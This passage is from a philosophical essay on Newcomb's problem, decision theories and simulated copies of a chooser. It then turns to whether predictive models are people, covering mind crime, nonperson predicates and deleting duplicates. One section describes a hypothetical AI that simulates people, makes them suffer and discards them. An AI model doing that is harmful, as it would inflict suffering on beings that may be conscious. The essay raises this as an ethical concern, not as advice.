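Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, because the simulated Anna has almost the same thoughts as the real one and is never sure that she isn't the real one. He also doubts that it is coherent, because it would require Anna to care about "me" but not about people who closely resemble her. Who she is changes from minute to minute, so by the same standard she would have no reason to care about her own future.

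That last step goes too far. Tomorrow's Anna will descend from today's and remember being her, but the real Anna remembers nothing of the simulated Anna's choice. The two share only their origin in the woman the predictor scanned, so they are more like sisters than like one person on two successive days. The simulation inherits the scanned woman's wish to have money for herself, but that doesn't settle who "herself" now refers to. A simulated Anna could consistently care about her own next half hour and not about how much money the real Anna gets.

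However, the argument requires the simulated Anna to care only a little about the real Anna. Suppose she values a dollar for the real Anna at a fraction c of what the real Anna would. Taking one box is then better if 1,000,000cs is greater than 1,000(1 − s). At even odds (s = 1/2), c only has to be more than a thousandth, and most people care more than that about a sister.

Caring about a copy can also change the answer to related puzzles in which nobody simulates anyone. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes a prisoner called Twinky and her clone. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish Twinky does better by confessing, whatever her clone does. But if she minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own, she should consider their combined sentence. That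 is two years if both stay silent and ten otherwise, so silence is never worse. Schwarz would still expect someone who cares in this way to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Her concern for a copy gives her a reason to take a single box only if she might *be* the copy.

### What the August 2026 paper concludes

Neal argues that causal decision theory gives the right answer in every version of Newcomb's problem, but that the answer depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor sorts people into groups and uses statistics, the chooser should take both boxes.

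He supports this with an "impersonal" version, in which the predictor studies a sample of people from a town and makes one prediction for everybody there. It fills the opaque box for every player from the town if most of the sample take one box, and for none if most take both. Two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than their one-boxing neighbours. If Anna thinks she is typical, taking one box will still feel like good news, because it is evidence that her town's boxes are full. Under evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how well things can be expected to go given that one performs them, she should therefore take one box. Neal thinks this is clearly a mistake, and that it is the same mistake when the predictor sorts people into many groups.

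If the predictor simulates her thoughts, Anna should take one box, and evidential and causal decision theory agree on this. Evidential decision theory puts the advantage of taking one box at $999,000 times the predictor's accuracy, while causal decision theory puts it at $499,500 whatever the accuracy. With an almost perfect predictor, the evidential figure is about twice the causal one. Neal explains that the causal figure is smaller because it covers the effect of only one Anna's choice, and two Annas are choosing.

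These conclusions depend on Neal's assumption of functionalism, under which a detailed simulation is conscious. If the simulation were a "zombie" with no experiences, he thinks Anna should treat its forecast like a statistical one and take both boxes. He also allows that the uncertainty may break the rules of the puzzle, which require players to know that the box was filled before they choose. In that case, a proper Newcomb's problem could not have an almost perfect predictor.

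Neal also considers a predictor that runs three simulations and goes with the majority. Anna's best policy is then to take both boxes with a probability of about 1 in 6,000. If one simulated Anna takes both, the other two will almost certainly outvote her, and if the real Anna does, she gains $1,000. The average benefit over always taking one box is eight cents. Neal thinks this refutes the idea that the real and simulated Annas are one person who must make the same choice. It shows that they can act differently, but someone who regards all four as Anna could reply that she makes only one choice, which is how often to take both boxes.

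The biggest gap in Neal's position is the case of a predictor that is almost perfect but simulates nobody. If the predictor used a theorem that gave Anna's choice directly, she could not be a simulation it was running, and Neal's reasoning would favour taking both boxes however accurate the theorem was. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway, on the grounds that only an entity's behaviour or function matters. This view is close to Aaronson's 2005 definition and hard to accept for the same reason. Anna can't seriously wonder whether she is a line in a proof, any more than she can wonder whether she is a printed table.

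### Choosing for everything that computes the same answer

Functional decision theory recommends one box here too, and it doesn't require Anna to doubt that she is real. According to Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), she should treat her decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. Two working calculators both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. In the same way, a good forecast and Anna's choice both depend on the function that Anna computes. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "subjunctive dependence", and it can hold whether the predictor uses a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation.

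Anna therefore imagines her choice and the forecast changing together, and gets the same averages that one-boxers usually cite. In the argument about simulations, however, she affects only the forecast if she is the simulation, and only the real choice if she is the real person.

An example from functional decision theory shows how little the predictor needs to know. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares imagine that Death tells you he is coming for you tomorrow. He has already predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo, and you will die if he is waiting in the city you choose. He may know nothing about how you think and have only an appointment book that lists where you will be. If the book is reliable, Levinstein and Soares say, its entry depends on what your decision procedure outputs. They contrast this with a predictor that looks only at eye colour, in a world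 where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed player should take both, because her eyes would be blue whatever she decided.

These examples are harder to tell apart than they look. The entries in the appointment book depend on your reasoning if someone filled it in by simulating you, but not if they did it by checking your eye colour. Reliability alone doesn't show which method they used, any more than it did with Aunt Bertha's table.

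Applying the theory also requires working out what would happen if a function gave an output that it doesn't in fact give. Schwarz points out that this is mathematically impossible, and that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from an impossible supposition. We could infer that the box would be full, that it would be empty, and that it would contain a round square. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a full theory of such suppositions, or of how similar two algorithms must be for their outputs to vary together. The intended answer is clear enough for exact copies, but much less clear for two brothers who think alike. MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about which algorithm a system runs.

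Schwarz's most awkward case for functional decision theory concerns a man deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make him miserable, but he is glad to exist, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If following it meant having no children, he would probably never have been born, so under the theory he should have them. Applying the same rule to the same question is enough to link the two men's choices under the theory, even though the father is neither a copy of his son nor a prediction of him.

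### Is there anyone in there?

Some functional decision theorists think that Anna's question about which woman she is has no answer. If two exact copies are in rooms that are exactly alike, someone who knew all the physical facts would have nothing left to learn about which one is "you", because the word refers to both until they see different things. On their view, Anna acts in two places at once rather than controlling a distant copy. They add that most predictors would share only a small part of her, the part that makes simple choices about money. A predictor might correctly predict that she will take one box without being able to predict what she would doodle while deciding.

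On this view, the advice about the boxes stays the same, but the sum means something different, since s can no longer be Anna's chance of being one woman rather than the other. The claim about copies also becomes more modest, because if a predictor shares only Anna's way of choosing between boxes, millions of other people may share it too.

A 2026 blog post, also called *Functional Decision Theory* and subtitled "Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong", attacks the appeal to simulations directly, using a case of MacAskill's. Anna sees two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. It errs once in a trillion trillion times, and it left a note that it had predicted Right. Under functional decision theory, she should take Left, because people who would take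 Left almost never find a bomb there.

Some defenders reply that Anna might be the simulation, in which case taking Left harms nobody. The post objects that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and Anna knows that she is. It adds that if she were a self-interested simulation, she wouldn't care what happened to the woman outside.

The objection about consciousness works against a crude predictor but less well against a detailed simulation, which a functionalist will say can't be unconscious. Even if it were unconscious, the simulation in Newcomb's problem would reason about itself just as Anna does, like the copy with the sore tooth, and would also take both boxes. Anna would be right that she wasn't the simulation, but she would find the opaque box empty. A causal decision theorist can accept this result because Anna's reasoning didn't cause the box to be empty.

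The objection about caring is weak when a million dollars is at stake, but the bomb changes what Anna stands to lose. If she is equally likely to be real or simulated, taking Left would kill her if she is real and save the real Anna $100 if she is simulated, so even a very caring Anna should pay the $100. The defenders have a stronger case if Anna is already sure that she is someone who takes Left. A real Anna of that kind would almost never see a bomb, so if the simulation includes one, an Anna who sees it is almost certainly simulated.

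### Models that are people

For questions about choice, it may be enough that a predictor gives the same answers Anna would. The main ethical question is whether the predictor contains someone who can be hurt, even if that person isn't Anna.

In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky worries that an AI whose task is to model the world around it might create models of people that are themselves people. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's path, which required following a simplified Uranus moment by moment. Likewise, the most accurate way to predict people may be to build something that works as they do. A detailed enough model of Yudkowsky would produce claims to be conscious for much the same reason he does. If such models were people, they would "die when they are disproven", and an AI might try out trillions of them and discard the ones that fit badly.

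Bostrom calls this kind of harm "mind crime". According to the EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode*, his 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes it as one of three basic ways a project to build a superintelligent machine could end in catastrophe. An entry on the discussion site GreaterWrong gives the example of an AI that simulates people to see how they would react to various situations, makes them suffer through each one, and then discards them. The AI could do this without affecting anything outside its own computer.

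LessWrong's entry on mindcrime stresses that the harm occurs if the model is a person, whether or not it is the *same* person as its subject. A model of Anna that got half her opinions wrong but could feel pain would therefore matter more morally than a perfect printed list of her answers.

A system might avoid simulating anyone in full by calculating with a range of possible Annas at once, as a forecaster works with a 30% chance of rain without imagining a particular shower. LessWrong's entry allows for this but warns that such a calculation might still contain enough of a person to be conscious. Yudkowsky agrees that it would be convenient if abstraction prevented consciousness, but asks how anyone could know that it does.

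### A test that can be wrong in only one direction

Yudkowsky proposes a "nonperson predicate", a test that returns 1 for every person and either 0 or 1 for anything else. A result of 0 means that the program is definitely not a person and is safe to run, but a result of 1 means only that it might be one.

A test that identifies programs that are not people should be easier to devise than a full theory of persons, because the only mistake that matters is clearing a program that is a person. A mushroom picker can eat safely if she recognises three edible species and leaves everything else alone. She will leave behind a lot of good mushrooms, but she doesn't need to know which of the others are poisonous or why. Similarly, a test could clear simple programs and reject all the difficult cases without deciding which of those are people. Engineers could also use several tests together, since a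 program is safe if any one of them clears it.

But the test also has to be useful. A test that returned "don't know" for every program would avoid dangerous mistakes, but nobody could ever run anything. The hard part is approving some of the complicated programs that predict people well. Yudkowsky says he has no test that does this, and he suspects that in practice nobody can resolve only half of the confusion about consciousness.

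We can't just ask an advanced AI to devise the test either. It might simulate people thinking about consciousness to work out what they would conclude after a thousand years, so we would need the test before we could safely ask for it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested restricting how the AI may investigate a hypothesis rather than which hypotheses it may consider, and Yudkowsky accepted the distinction. An AI could then prove things about what Anna would do without running the model that would be Anna.

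Under Aaronson's 2005 definition, anything that predicts Anna well enough is Anna, so any program that predicts her that well is a person, and no correct test could show otherwise. Engineers would have to choose between inaccurate models and models with moral claims. Someone who thinks the method matters can hope to find accurate models that use shortcuts which don't create a person.

### Deleting one of several copies

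Suppose a computer is running two identical, conscious simulations of Anna, and someone deletes one. On the view Bostrom calls Unification, the two simulations produce only one experience, so the deletion may remove nothing. People who think there are two experiences can still disagree about whether the second adds value.

In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) imagines that Alice and several other people are dying at 21, and that we can scan their brains and let them live on inside a computer. We could run one further life for each of N people, or run exactly the same life for Alice N times. No run affects any other, and nobody outside is watching. Running Alice repeatedly would probably be cheaper, because it needs only one scan. If every good life adds the same value, we should then choose N Alices.

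Kent finds this hard to believe and distinguishes two ways of rejecting it. "Replication futility" is the view that running Alice's life again adds no value. "Replication inferiority" is the weaker view that N runs of her life are worth less than N different lives. He is drawn to at least the weaker view. He would be happy if someone promised him an extra year of life, but he would feel little extra gratitude on hearing that the same year would be run many times.

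Kent also thinks that tiny differences can't matter much. If a second identical life adds nothing, changing the shade of one spot in Alice's vision slightly for a moment can hardly make it worth a whole life. Otherwise an AI trying to create as many valuable lives as possible could run whichever life takes the fewest resources everywhere, with trivial variations. But this view requires an account of how different two lives must be before both count in full, and Kent notes that the same question might apply to worker ants.

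Kent discusses creating copies, and what follows for deleting them is less certain. If a duplicate adds nothing, deleting it before its life diverges seems to take nothing away, provided the other one continues. This covers very few real cases, because two Annas with different visitors will soon have different memories and plans, and deleting one will then end a life that nobody else is living. Kent's examples are also all of good lives, and replication futility is much harder to believe for a brain in agony, as in Bostrom's example.

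Brian Tomasik proposes on his website, Reducing Suffering, that if you couldn't tell from the inside which of two versions of your brain you were, both deserve equal moral weight. On this view, being made of silicon or waking up second wouldn't make one Anna matter less than the other. But the principle doesn't settle how much the two count together, since it allows them to count as one person each or as half a person each.

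By 2016, Tomasik thought his principle was slightly inadequate. It relies on knowing which systems are versions of you, and he asks whether even a tiny model of your general behaviour would count. The principle also leaves unclear what "telling" involves, since some people can't speak or press a button. Someone could paint a sign on a rock claiming that the rock is you and can't tell the difference. A lookup table would output the same claim, though Tomasik thinks it probably isn't conscious.

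On Parfit's view, little of what matters is lost when the predictor in Newcomb's problem switches off the simulated Anna, provided the real Anna later has exactly the same half hour of thoughts. She will then remember everything the simulated Anna would have remembered. The people in GreaterWrong's example are much worse off, because nobody outside the simulation goes through what they go through, and they would still have suffered even if deleting them were harmless.

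### Ordinary models of people

We all have mental models of other people. Ben's model of Anna is good enough for him to order her lunch, and novelists sometimes know what a character would say in scenes they never write. If any good predictor were a copy, Ben might be killing a limited copy of Anna whenever he forgot something about her, and a novelist who gave a convincing character a painful illness would bear some responsibility for that character's pain.

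Aaronson can say that these models aren't nearly good enough, since his stricter version requires the right response to every situation. But he has also suggested that a copy might exist only while it makes one choice, and some choices are very easy to predict. If Anna always takes one box because she wants a million dollars, a slip of paper with "one box" written on it predicts that choice perfectly. Burning the slip would harm nobody, and if Anna died, keeping it wouldn't make her family feel that she had survived.

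Existing digital twins are somewhere between the slip of paper and a person. Peng's twins accounted for less than a twentieth of the variation between participants' answers, so researchers can delete them without worrying that they are deleting the participants. Whether the language model behind the twins has any experiences is a separate question, and making Anna's twin more accurate wouldn't settle it.
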